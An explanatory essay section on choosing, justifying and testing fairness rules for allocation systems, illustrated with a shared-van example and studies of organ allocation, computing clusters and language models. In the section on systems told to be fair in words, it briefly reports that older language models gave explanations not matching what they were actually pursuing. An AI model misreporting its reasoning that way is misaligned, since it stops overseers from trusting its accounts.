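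All but one of the participants who discussed how much each model's vote should count thought that a person's influence should depend on their role. On average they gave 46 per cent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. The people who eat the food had no vote, which is a serious gap in a system meant to direct food to those in greater need. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, who rarely know where the food comes from, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

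In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) treat combining data of this kind as a choice about who benefits. They estimated people's preferences from judgements about kidney allocation, the food-donation and Moral Machine data, and ratings of chatbot answers. They then calculated how much better or worse a system's decisions would suit each participant than random choices would. Each way of combining the preferences therefore produces a gain or loss for each of them.

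In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, maximising total gain left some people worse off than random choices would have, and so did standard training on pooled ratings. Setting a minimum for each person's result prevented losses beyond that level, but the average gain fell as the minimum rose. There was less conflict in the kidney and food data, because participants mostly agreed on whether a factor should count for or against an option and disagreed about how much. In the Moral Machine and chatbot data, they also disagreed about the direction.

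But this analysis measures gains and losses only for the people who answered the questions. In the kidney data, a floor protects participants from a system that acts against their opinions, but it doesn't help a patient whom every participant ranks last. That patient would need a floor on the chance of getting a kidney.

### Majority votes and minorities

The company could have a panel of three vote on the rule itself instead of inferring one from judgements about cases. Suppose the first member wants to maximise total welfare and accepts the product rule as a compromise. The second likes the product rule best, and prefers protecting the worst off to maximising total welfare, which ignores distribution. The third wants to protect the worst off and strongly objects to the product rule because it favours Ana for owning a car.

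| Panel member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
| Second | Product | Worst-off | Sum |
| Third | Worst-off | Sum | Product |

Each rule loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so the panel's majority preferences form a cycle, a problem that Arrow's theorem generalises. If the chair holds a vote between two of the rules and then puts the winner against the third, the third rule always wins, so the chair can decide the result by choosing which rule to leave until last.

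The members can avoid the circle by voting on α, the setting that runs from the sum rule to the worst-off rule, if each prefers settings closer to their own favourite. The middle favourite then beats every other setting, so favourites of 0, 1 and 5 lead to 1. But a vote on α gives the third member no way to express their objection to the product rule, which concerns the rule's fallback rather than how much priority the worst off should have.

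A stable majority can be worse for a minority than majority preferences that form a circle. Suppose the riders vote each Saturday on where the van goes, and Ana and Ben always want the coast while Cal always wants the town. After nine Saturdays, the van has gone to the coast every time. A proportional method counts past wins against a group. For example, the system could divide the number of supporters each destination has by one more than its number of past wins, then choose the destination with the higher result. Many countries use this calculation to share out seats in parliament. With this method, the coast wins six Saturdays and the town wins three.

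Proportional methods work well when there are many decisions of similar importance. But if Cal needs to go to town for dialysis every week, three trips in nine are not nearly enough, and Cal's claim to the other six does not depend on how many riders agree.

Another way to serve a minority is to draw one rider at random and follow that rider's choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their model, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences in such a draw. But the draw can exclude a good compromise. Ana and Ben would choose option 1 and Cal would choose option 3, so Cal would get 19 points on average. Option 2, which nobody would choose, would give Cal 35.

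A minority can also have a veto in proportion to its size. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose such a rule for deciding which options a society should consider acceptable. A group can block an option if it passes two tests:

- Every member of the group finds the option unacceptable.
- The share of all options that every member ranks above it is larger than one minus the group's share of the voters.

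Cal is a third of the riders, so Cal can block a timetable if more than two thirds of the timetables are better for Cal. Three of the four original timetables are better for Cal than option 1, so Cal can block it. Ana and Ben can together block options 3 and 4 under the same rule. If they all use their vetoes, only option 2 remains.

However, the result depends on which options are considered. If the company first removes option 4, which is worse for everyone than option 3, exactly two thirds of the remaining timetables are better for Cal than option 1. The veto requires more than two thirds, so Cal loses it. Removing a Pareto-dominated option is normally harmless, but here it would bring back option 1, the worst timetable for Cal.

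### How training on pooled ratings counts votes

Developers apply an aggregation rule when they train a language model on pooled human ratings, even if they don't think of it as voting. People compare pairs of answers, a scoring model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with complete data and an unrestricted scoring model, the scores rank answers as the Borda rule does. An answer ranks highly if people usually prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. Training therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. An and Du (2026) describe the mathematical objectives used in this training as implicit aggregation rules in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social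 Choice*.

Halpern and colleagues identify several failures. Near-copies of an answer can change the ranking, as they can in any Borda vote. Among the first three van timetables, option 1 beats option 2 by 4 points to 3. If the menu also contains two near-copies of option 2, each slightly worse for everyone, option 2 beats option 1 by 9 to 8. This matters in practice because language models constantly produce paraphrases. Training can also give a lower score to an answer that everyone prefers, because one set of parameters has to score every answer and the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that this can still happen with several more flexible kinds of scoring model. Comparisons also do not record how strongly people feel. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent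 population looks the same as one split between strong and opposite preferences.

The proposed repairs address different failures. Developers can give less weight to answers that have many near-copies. They can also choose comparisons that evenly cover the possible differences between answers. Hollender and Kraiczy show that this restores respect for unanimity in an idealised case with a simple scoring model. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person provide enough information to apply other rules, such as the product rule. Developers can also replace the score with a maximal lottery, a random mix of answers that no alternative beats on average. For the panel of three, the lottery would give each rule an equal chance. But when one option beats every other by a majority, as option 1 does among the riders, the lottery always selects it, so this repair would not help Cal.

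### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Ana and Cal both know which timetable suits them, and this can bias their choice of rule. A veil of ignorance removes this bias by having people choose a rule before they know their own position. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea in 2023, in five studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant belonged to a tree-harvesting group, where some members had dense fields and others had sparse ones, and chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. The assistant could either maximise the group's harvest, mostly by helping members in dense fields, or give priority to the worst-off members.

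Participants who did not know which field they would have chose priority for the worst off more often than those who knew. They also mentioned fairness more often when giving reasons for their choice, and neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained the difference. When they later learned their position and could choose again, they were more likely to keep their original principle, even if changing it would have benefited them. The last finding is especially relevant to a machine's rule because people will eventually discover how the rule treats them.

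The experiments offered only two principles, and the other members of the group were computer players, so a selfish choice left no real person worse off. Participants could have favoured a different principle if they had been offered more. In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran experiments in which groups behind a veil of ignorance discussed several principles for distributing income. Most groups chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose the worst-off rule.

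Whoever sets up the veil also decides whose positions the person choosing behind it might end up in. Someone with an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Cal has no reason to think about the neighbour whom the van wakes at five. The promise to Cal won't affect the choice either unless the description includes it. Even with self-interest removed, people behind the veil can still disagree about what is right. Harsanyi and Rawls both imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but Harsanyi arrived at the sum rule and Rawls gave priority to the worst off.

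### Principles that people can accept

Another approach is to look for a rule that the company can justify to everyone the system affects, even if some of them would have chosen a different one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI rather than true ones. By fair, he means principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. He considers three ways to find them: identifying values that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights; choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance; and combining people's views through social choice.

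With the philosopher Geoff Keeling, Gabriel later developed an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025) argues against two common goals for AI, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. It argues that neither goal gives a system enough guidance when it serves several parties, or gives the people affected a reason to accept what it does. Even if a dispatch system followed the van company's intentions perfectly, Cal could still ask why those intentions should decide who gets to hospital. Gabriel and Keeling would align AI with principles that come from fair processes, which can lead to different principles in different settings. In work on justice, Gabriel adds that where egalitarian norms apply to an AI system, it must also support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst off.

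*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly proposes, based on the contractualism of Rawls and Scanlon, that an AI system should follow standards that nobody affected can reasonably reject. This excludes some rules immediately. The company could not justify option 1 to Cal by saying that Ana is the manager's friend. But several rules may remain. Cal can object to the sum rule, Ana to the worst-off rule, and Ben to a product rule that rewards Ana for having a car. To decide which objections are reasonable enough to defeat a rule, the company has to take a position on the original dispute. The paper accepts that people may not agree, but expresses the hope that they will at least negotiate to avoid the worst outcomes.

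Who takes part in the justification also matters. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished between working out a justification alone and arguing with the people affected, who can then contest it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes an intermediate proposal, in which an AI system anticipates the objections that affected people would make. It adds that current language models still fall short of the standards for deliberation and representation when they simulate people's views on contested ethical questions. Even a much better simulation of Cal could not report a missed appointment that nobody had recorded. Simulated objections may help a designer prepare for a discussion with the people affected, but they are a poor substitute for it.

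The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov doubt that existing methods can justify a machine's decisions where reasonable people disagree. In 2025 they examined three: collecting judgements from the public, training on human ratings, and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles. They argued that none gives people who disagree with a decision a good reason to think it is correct, or a good political reason to accept it anyway. If someone thinks age should not affect who gets a kidney, learning that 289 strangers disagreed gives them no reason to change their mind, and those strangers had no authority to decide.

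The second half of this objection may be answerable. People often accept laws they think are mistaken, because they had a vote, can campaign for a change and can go to court. Those affected by a fairness rule could accept it for similar reasons if they had a real part in choosing it and could challenge it later. The participants in the food-donation study trusted the resulting system and thought it fair, which is encouraging. But they had volunteered for a year-long project, and their trust is not evidence that someone who lost out and had never heard of the project would accept the result.

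### Treating disagreement as uncertainty

Even without disagreement between people, a designer may be unsure which moral theory is right. The designer can give each theory a credence, a probability that expresses their confidence in it. The best-known proposal is to multiply each option's score under each theory by the credence in that theory, add the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

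Suppose the designer has 70 per cent credence in the sum rule and 30 per cent in the worst-off rule. The calculation is the same as for a weighted mixture of two criteria, with the credences as weights, so the result depends on the scales in the same way. The next table shows how the choice changes with the method of comparing the two rules.

| How the designer scores the theories | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
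|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare, and lowest welfare | 40.3 | **44.3** | 40.1 |
| Total welfare, and lowest welfare | **115** | 112 | 97.5 |
| Each theory from 0 to 1 across options 1 to 3 | **0.70** | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Each theory from 0 to 1 across options 1 to 4 | 0.70 | **0.75** | 0.47 |

Using the total instead of the average triples the sum rule's scores, which is enough to change the choice. Rescaling the theories' scores to a common range has the same weakness as rescaling the riders' welfare. The choice depends on whether option 4 is available, even though neither theory would ever select it.

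Weighting by credence also gives extreme theories great influence. If the designer has a credence of 1 per cent in a theory under which some outcome is a million times worse than any outcome under the other theories, that theory will usually determine the decision. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt examined an alternative in which imagined representatives of the theories bargain, each with bargaining power that depends on the credence in their theory. They used a version of the product rule that raises each theory's gain to the power of the credence in it. Like the product rule for people, it works with separate scales, so it doesn't require comparing stakes across theories and is less prone to fanaticism.

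It needs a fallback for when the theories fail to agree, such as drawing a theory at random, with chances equal to the credences, and following it. With equal credences, the draw between options 1 and 3 gives an average total of 141.5 and an average lowest welfare of 24. Option 2 gives 145 and 35, so it is better than the draw under both theories. If the credence in the sum rule is 70 per cent, the draw gives an average total of 148.9. Option 2 is then worse than the draw under the sum rule, and no single timetable is better than the draw under both theories. The theories could still agree on a mixture, such as options 1 and 2 in alternate weeks. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that weighting by credence is the better approach overall, despite its problems.

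Either method can help a designer who is unsure, but neither settles a disagreement between the riders, because credences are a particular person's degrees of belief. If Ana is certain of the sum rule and Cal is certain of the worst-off rule, a designer who gives each theory 50 per cent is giving Ana and Cal equal votes rather than reporting anyone's uncertainty, and should defend that choice as a way of sharing power.

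### Who should hold the decision

Someone has to choose the panel, the voting weights, the menu of principles or the credences before any of these procedures can start. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, and they leave open who that should be. An and Du also list the governance of alignment objectives as an open problem in their field.

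Designers understand the system best, which is a good reason to have them explain the options but a much weaker reason to let them choose. Freedman and colleagues argue that AI researchers should be closely involved in setting weights because they can see technical consequences that others would miss. For example, few people would guess that a tie-breaking rule could nearly double one patient's chances compared with another's. But knowing what a weight does is different from having the authority to decide who should lose by it.

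The operator has better local knowledge and usually has to answer for the results. In the food-donation study, participants gave the charity's staff the largest share of the votes because the staff knew the whole operation. It helped that the charity's aims were close to those of the people it served. A carmaker's aims are less likely to match those of everyone its cars affect, because only the passengers pay for them. In surveys published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people approved of driverless cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but preferred to buy cars that would protect their own passengers. If a carmaker let its customers choose the rule, its cars would put pedestrians at greater risk than those customers thought right.

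A legislature can protect people who are not customers, and its decisions bind those who disagree. It can ban the use of certain facts, as the German commission proposed for age, and require minimum levels of service or a right to appeal. But it is poorly suited to setting α for every dispatch system, and an elected majority can neglect a minority, just as Ana and Ben can outvote Cal.

The people affected know most about what the rule will do to them and have the strongest claim to a say in it, but consulting them does not give them the power to decide. For example, a patient group warned about the five-year limit in the British liver score three years before the launch, and the limit stayed. People who already use a system can also neglect those outside it, such as the neighbour or next year's patients.

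These strengths and weaknesses favour dividing the decision. A legislature or regulator can set limits that no local majority may cross. The designer can then explain in plain terms who would gain and lose under each option, and the people affected or their representatives can choose the trade-off within those limits. The operator runs the system and must ask them again before changing the rule.

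The process for choosing a fairness rule needs to be more formal when the stakes are higher or when people cannot leave. Three riders and a van company can agree on a rule in an afternoon, and a rider who dislikes it may be able to find other transport. A patient waiting for a liver has nowhere else to go, and many of the people the rule will affect are not yet ill. They need representatives with enough votes to influence which rule is chosen.

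## Testing the rule before and after it is put to use

Once the riders and the company have agreed on a rule, they still need to find out whether the software follows it and whether they like the results. Engineers have standards for certifying that a control system is stable. Hall and colleagues argue that industry urgently needs a similar way to certify that a system shares resources as society wants. Until one exists, a designer can run several checks, starting with the easiest.

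### Checks before launch

The designer can change one fact about one person and see whether that person's priority moves in the right direction. This catches mistakes in a model, such as the British liver score's prediction that cancer would make a patient live longer. Writing down the expected direction beforehand helps, because people can find a reason for almost any result afterwards. For the van, swapping Ana's and Cal's data should swap their results, and adding a timetable that is worse for everyone should change nothing. If a slower wheelchair ramp reduces what Cal gets from each hour, the sum rule may give Cal fewer hours. The software is then working correctly, but the riders may decide they chose the wrong rule.

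Testing one person at a time doesn't show what happens when many people compete, so the designer also needs to simulate a whole population. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* describes how the US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network replaced the regional boundaries for kidney offers with a circle of 250 nautical miles in 2021. Simulations projected better access across the country, including for children, women, ethnic minorities and people who are hard to match. An early study at one large centre found more offers and more transplants, but there were also concerns about lower-quality organs, longer periods in cold storage and kidneys that were slow to start working. Measuring access alone would not reveal any of these.

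The simulation should report results both by group and for the worst-off tenth of people, because either measure alone can miss a problem. Suppose a fleet serves 50 riders in each of two districts. In both districts, 45 riders have a welfare of 60 and five have 10. Both districts average 55, so the report by group would not reveal that the worst-off tenth averages only 10. If instead everyone in one district had 60 and everyone in the other had 50, the worst-off tenth would average a respectable 50, and only the report by group would show that one district gets worse service. It also matters whether the same people are in the worst-off tenth every month.

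Varying the weights and measurements shows when the decision changes. If every number in the van table were off by up to 7 per cent in either direction, the product rule would still select option 2. Option 3 could win with errors of 8 per cent, and option 1 could win with errors of 12 per cent. These are worst cases, in which all the errors favour the same option. If the company can't measure welfare that accurately, it should ask the riders directly about the trade-off between options 2 and 3.

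Finally, the designer should compare the rule with a much simpler one, such as a queue or a lottery. If the riders take turns choosing the week's timetable, they get the same averages as from drawing a rider at random, including Cal's 19 points. Nobody has a reason to lie, and the total is about 148, slightly above the 145 for option 2, but Cal gets 16 points less than under option 2. Option 2 is therefore worth the work of measuring welfare if the riders care about those 16 points, but not if they care only about the total.

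### How a recipient can gain by lying

The checks so far assume honest data. Once the rule is in use, some of the data comes from people who may benefit from falsifying it. The next table shows what one rider can achieve with a false report if the others are honest.

| Rule | Choice if all are honest | False report | New choice | What the liar really gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | Cal scores option 3 at 76 instead of 38 | 3 | Cal goes from 10 to 38 |
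| Product | 2 | Ana scores options 2 and 3 at 30 each, instead of 60 and 45 | 1 | Ana goes from 60 to 90 |
| Worst-off | 3 | Ana scores options 3 and 4 at 34 each, instead of 45 and 37 | 2 | Ana goes from 45 to 60 |

Under the sum rule, Cal can get his way just by exaggerating his scores. Capping the scores at 100 doesn't solve the problem, because if all three riders give 100 to their favourite and nothing to the rest, option 1 wins by 200 to 100 and the sum rule becomes a majority vote. Under the product rule, Ana would gain nothing by multiplying all her scores by the same factor, but she can pretend that the compromises hurt her more than they do. She could also claim to own a car that gives her a welfare of 50 without the van, which would also produce option 1.

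Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, removed the incentive to lie from a version of the product rule without charging anyone money. Their method withholds part of what it could hand out. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal share 90 van hours, and each rider values every hour equally. The product rule gives them 30 hours each. Without Ana, Ben and Cal would get 45 each, so her presence reduces each of them to two thirds of that. The method multiplies the two fractions and gives Ana 4/9 of her 30 hours, or about 13. Ben and Cal get the same, and 50 hours go unused. If Ana lies in a way that hurts the others, her own fraction shrinks. The method guarantees everyone at least 37 per cent of what the product rule would have given them, and Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful method can guarantee more than half of that amount.

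Checking some of the answers may take fewer resources. Das describes work with Estornell and Vorobeychik on how audits after the event can make honesty worthwhile. Suppose the company audits Ana's report with probability p and gives her no van that week if it catches her lying. Lying then gives her 90(1 − p) points on average. If p is above a third, that is less than the 60 she gets by being honest. The company could hardly impose the same penalty on Cal if it meant missing dialysis, so it would do better to verify medical journeys before it draws up the timetable.

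### Dominant Resource Fairness and its price

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) presents a rule for computing clusters that resists such lies without discarding anything. It is designed for users who need several resources in fixed proportions. A user's dominant resource is the one their tasks use most of, as a fraction of the total supply. The rule gives all users an equal share of their dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible.

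Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, explain dominant resource fairness with a cluster of 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so memory is that user's dominant resource, at 2/9 of the supply. Each of the second user's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so processors are that user's dominant resource, at 1/3 of the supply. The rule lets the first user run three tasks and the second run two, which uses all the processors and gives each user two thirds of the supply of their dominant resource.

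The first user ends up worse off by either overstating or understating their processor needs. If they claim to need 2 processors per task, they receive 4.5 processors and 9 gigabytes, enough for only 2.25 real tasks, because the inflated claim uses up the processors sooner and stops everyone's share from growing. If they claim to need half a processor, they receive 14.4 gigabytes but only 1.8 processors, enough for 1.8 tasks. Parkes and colleagues prove that a group of users can't gain by lying together either. Under the rule, no user would prefer another's allocation, nothing that anyone could use is wasted, and everyone does at least as well as they would with an equal split of every resource.

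The rule can lower total welfare. Suppose ten users share processors and memory. One needs only processors, one needs only memory, and the other eight need both equally. If we measure welfare as the fraction of the dominant resource that each user gets, the rule gives everyone 1/9, for a total of 1.11. Giving each specialist all of their resource would raise the total to 2 but leave the other eight with nothing. With m resources, the rule's total can be as low as about 1/m of the highest possible total. Parkes and colleagues show that any method that prevents envy, resists lying or guarantees everyone the value of an equal split has this same worst case.

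It may seem unfair to judge a rule against a total that leaves eight people with nothing. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) instead compares truthful methods with the fair optimum, the best allocation that prevents envy and guarantees everyone the value of an equal split. For two resources, it gives a truthful method that comes very close. With ten users, the fair optimum is at most 10 per cent higher than that method's result, and the gap shrinks as users join. With m resources, where m is three or more, any truthful method with the equal-split guarantee can still fall to 1/m of the fair optimum, and randomising doesn't help.

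The rule has other limits in practice. Narayana and Kash (2021), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations with Limited Demands*, show that it is often inefficient when each user has a finite amount of work to finish. Adding resources can also leave one person with less. In the earlier example with van and staff hours, adding staff leaves Ben with one fewer trip, as it does under the product rule. The rule also assumes that each person uses resources in fixed proportions, which fits a computing job better than a rider who can sometimes take the bus. Finally, it ignores need unless the designer adds weights.

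### When a treatment raises a patient's priority

People can also change the facts that a rule measures without lying about them. In October 2018 the American system for allocating donor hearts to adults went from three priority levels to six. A patient's level depends partly on their treatment, since doctors use the most drastic support for the sickest patients. But doctors choose the treatment, so they can affect the patient's level.

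Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, compared 1,567 patients listed between December 2018 and April 2019 with 1,606 listed in the same months a year earlier. They worked out the level each earlier patient would have had under the new rules. The share of patients listed with a balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart from inside the aorta, rose by 4 percentage points. The share listed with a request for an exception rose by 12 points, while the share on low doses of heart-strengthening drugs fell by 18. The share of patients at the second-highest level was 14 points higher than expected.

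Later studies found similar changes. Patients with certain conditions that stiffen or thicken the heart mostly joined the list at the fourth level but were at the second when they received a transplant. According to *Impact of the new heart allocation policy*, they apparently moved up by receiving balloon pumps, although such treatments do not generally benefit them. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* reports that surgeons, by contrast, implanted far fewer long-term pumps after the new rules moved stable patients with these pumps from the second-highest priority to the fourth level by default.

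These figures don't show why any particular doctor chose a treatment. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* suggests that the new rules may have brought in sicker patients, as intended, and that temporary devices had become more widely available. After the change, fewer of the very urgent patients who were not on a heart-lung machine died or deteriorated while waiting, and three-year survival stayed about the same. So the policy may have achieved much of its purpose even if some patients received a device mainly to move up the list.

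Exceptions are harder to defend. A hospital can request a higher urgency level for a patient waiting for a heart by arguing that the patient's need is as urgent as that of others at that level. The patient gets the higher level at once, before a regional board reviews the request. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, studied 11,508 patients with such requests. The boards approved 97 per cent of the requests. More than a quarter of the patients received a new heart before the board received the paperwork, including 174 whose requests the boards later denied. Ahn and colleagues could trace 163 of those 174 hearts, and estimate that hospitals could otherwise have offered them to 11,374 other candidates.

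In *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026) checked patients with exceptions against a 50-point score that predicts death on the waiting list. At the highest level, 33 per cent of patients with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 2 per cent of patients who met the standard criteria. But most patients with exceptions scored 40 or more, so abolishing exceptions would harm people who need them. A ranking based on the score would be harder to influence, because the score relies mainly on blood tests and leaves out balloon pumps. It still counts heart-lung machines and implanted pumps, so an operator using it would have to watch how often doctors used those.

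Before launch, the operator of any allocation system can record how often each fact that raises a person's priority occurs, then compare new figures with that record every few months. The operator should also decide appeals before handing over anything it can't take back. Urgent patients can't wait a week for a committee, so their appeals need a reviewer who can answer within hours.

### Systems told to be fair in words

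Some operators may skip the formula and tell a language model to divide things fairly. Hosseini and Khanna gave four models of the 2024 generation ten problems that people had answered in a 2007 experiment. In one, three people share three goods and 5 units of money. The first person values the goods at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. Each person ends up with 45 if the first gets the first good, the second gets the second good and all the money, and the third gets the third good. Among the human participants, 55 per cent found this solution. GPT-4o proposed it in 8 per cent of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 in none.

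In another problem, a third of the people chose the only perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o chose it once in a hundred attempts and the other models never did. When the models chose from a menu of divisions, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. The other two models almost never picked it.

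Part of the problem may have been a lack of skill, since the models often gave out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most and made errors when comparing values. The human answer is also not always the right one to copy. In every problem except the one with 5 units of money described above, the most equal division was Pareto-dominated, so people who chose it were levelling down.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, on questions that 150 people had answered. Each question described four pirates dividing ten items and asked one of them either whether their share was acceptable or whether they would like to swap with another pirate. The models ranked the standards of fairness in the same order as people did but applied them much more strictly. They nearly always accepted a share that gave them no reason for envy, but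 usually rejected shares that met only a looser standard, which people accepted about half the time. In one comparison, people accepted 80 per cent of shares when they could see only their own and 86 per cent when they could see everyone's, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33 per cent and 19 per cent. Its answers matched those of individual people 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Phi-4, a much smaller model.

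More than 80 per cent of the time, the models also took trades that helped both sides, while people did so less than half the time. But many people made trades that helped someone else at their own expense, which most models never did.

These results show that strictness has a drawback. A model negotiating for Cal might reject a timetable that Cal would gladly accept, and leave everyone without a van. The results don't show that newer models would divide things more equally, because a pirate judging a share is in a different position from a planner dividing goods for others.

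In both studies, the answers depended on the form of the question. Han and colleagues found that three models' written reasoning was mostly about fair shares or envy when they were asked whether a share was acceptable, and about their own payoff when they were asked about a swap. An operator can test for this by presenting the same case as an open question, a menu and a yes-or-no choice, with the names in a different order each time. If the division changes, the instruction to be fair hasn't settled which rule applies. Han and colleagues suggest asking the model to state its criterion. This helps, but Hosseini and Khanna found that the older models often gave explanations that didn't match what they were trying to achieve. It is safer to have the model turn the riders' messages into data and let an ordinary program apply the agreed formula.

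### How people react when a machine gives them less

A rule can also change how recipients feel about each other. Claure, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, had 232 people play a shared game of Tetris in pairs. Before each block fell, an allocator decided who would control it. In some pairs each player got half the blocks, and in others one got 90 per cent and the other 10. The researchers told some pairs that the allocator was a person and others that it was an AI system, although it was always the same kind of algorithm.

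| Average rating | 10% of blocks | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the distribution, from 1 to 5 | 2.81 | 3.66 | 3.84 |
| Fairness of the process, from 1 to 5 | 2.80 | 3.41 | 3.47 |
| Closeness to the other player, from 1 to 7 | 2.73 | 3.57 | 3.47 |

Players who got less felt more distant from their partner, even though the partner had not caused the unequal allocation. Whether they thought a person or a machine had made the allocation didn't affect how fair they found the split. But players who got more saw their partner as less dominant if they believed an AI system had made the allocation. Claure and colleagues suggest that people may assume a machine is objective and conclude that the partner deserved less.

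The players who got 90 per cent of the blocks gave the distribution its highest fairness rating, so an operator who surveys users should not rely on the average. In the unequal pairs, the average rating was about 3.3, but the two players' ratings were a full point apart. Players also underestimated the inequality. Those with 10 per cent of the blocks thought they had about 24 per cent, and those with 90 per cent thought they had about 70.

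Unequal pairs scored higher as a team, with 896 points on average against 548. But the designer may be able to treat the weaker player fairly without lowering the team's score. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019) describes an algorithm that learns who plays better but guarantees each player a minimum share of the turns. In its Tetris experiment, this increased trust without lowering the team's performance. Stronger and weaker players disagreed about how fair the distribution was when the guaranteed minimum was 25 per cent, but not when it was 33 or 50.

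These were short games between strangers, with little at stake and no explanation of the allocation. Someone who waits years for an organ may react very differently. But even in a game, a machine's choice affected how two people saw each other, so the van company should ask riders whether they are satisfied and how they are getting along with each other.

### The completed specification for the van

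The written specification should let someone who wasn't involved repeat the tests and challenge any of the choices. For the van, it could read as follows.

| Item | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Recipients | Ana, Ben, Cal and the neighbour beside the parking place. A limit on early departures protects the neighbour, who has no welfare score. |
| Measure | How much of the travel a rider needs that week the timetable makes possible, from 0 to 100. The company checks medical appointments and work shifts against documents. Riders declare other journeys, and the company compares a sample with the trips they later make. |
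| Comparability | A point for Ana need not equal a point for Cal. For everyone, zero means a week without the van. |
| Rule and parameters | Remove any timetable that misses a medical appointment, breaks the promise of Tuesdays to Cal or has the van leave before seven. If none remains, give up the seven o'clock limit first and the promise second. Then choose the highest product of scores, with equal weights and a fallback of zero for everyone, including Ana, whether or not she owns a car. |
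| Time | Apply the product to each rider's actual total over 12 weeks. Start again when someone joins or leaves. Keep debts from broken promises on a separate record until the company repays them. |
| Chance | If two riders have equal claims to one seat, toss a coin once and record the result. |
| Approval | Ben and Cal agreed. Ana preferred the sum rule but accepted this one until the review. The neighbour agreed to the departure limit. The company can't change the rule without asking all four again. |
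| Appeals | The depot manager can change a day's timetable, must first hear from anyone who would lose by it, and must decide before the van leaves. |
| Review | 1 June 2027, or earlier if a rider misses a medical appointment or the manager grants more than three appeals in a month. |

This specification selects option 2 every week if the original four timetables are always on offer and the company uses the version of option 2 that keeps Cal's Tuesdays. The measure is the weakest part of the specification, because Ana could understate how many of her leisure journeys a compromise allows. The company would notice only if the sample showed her making trips she had said were impossible. At the review she can also dispute the fallback, because counting a car of her own would change the first week's choice to option 1.
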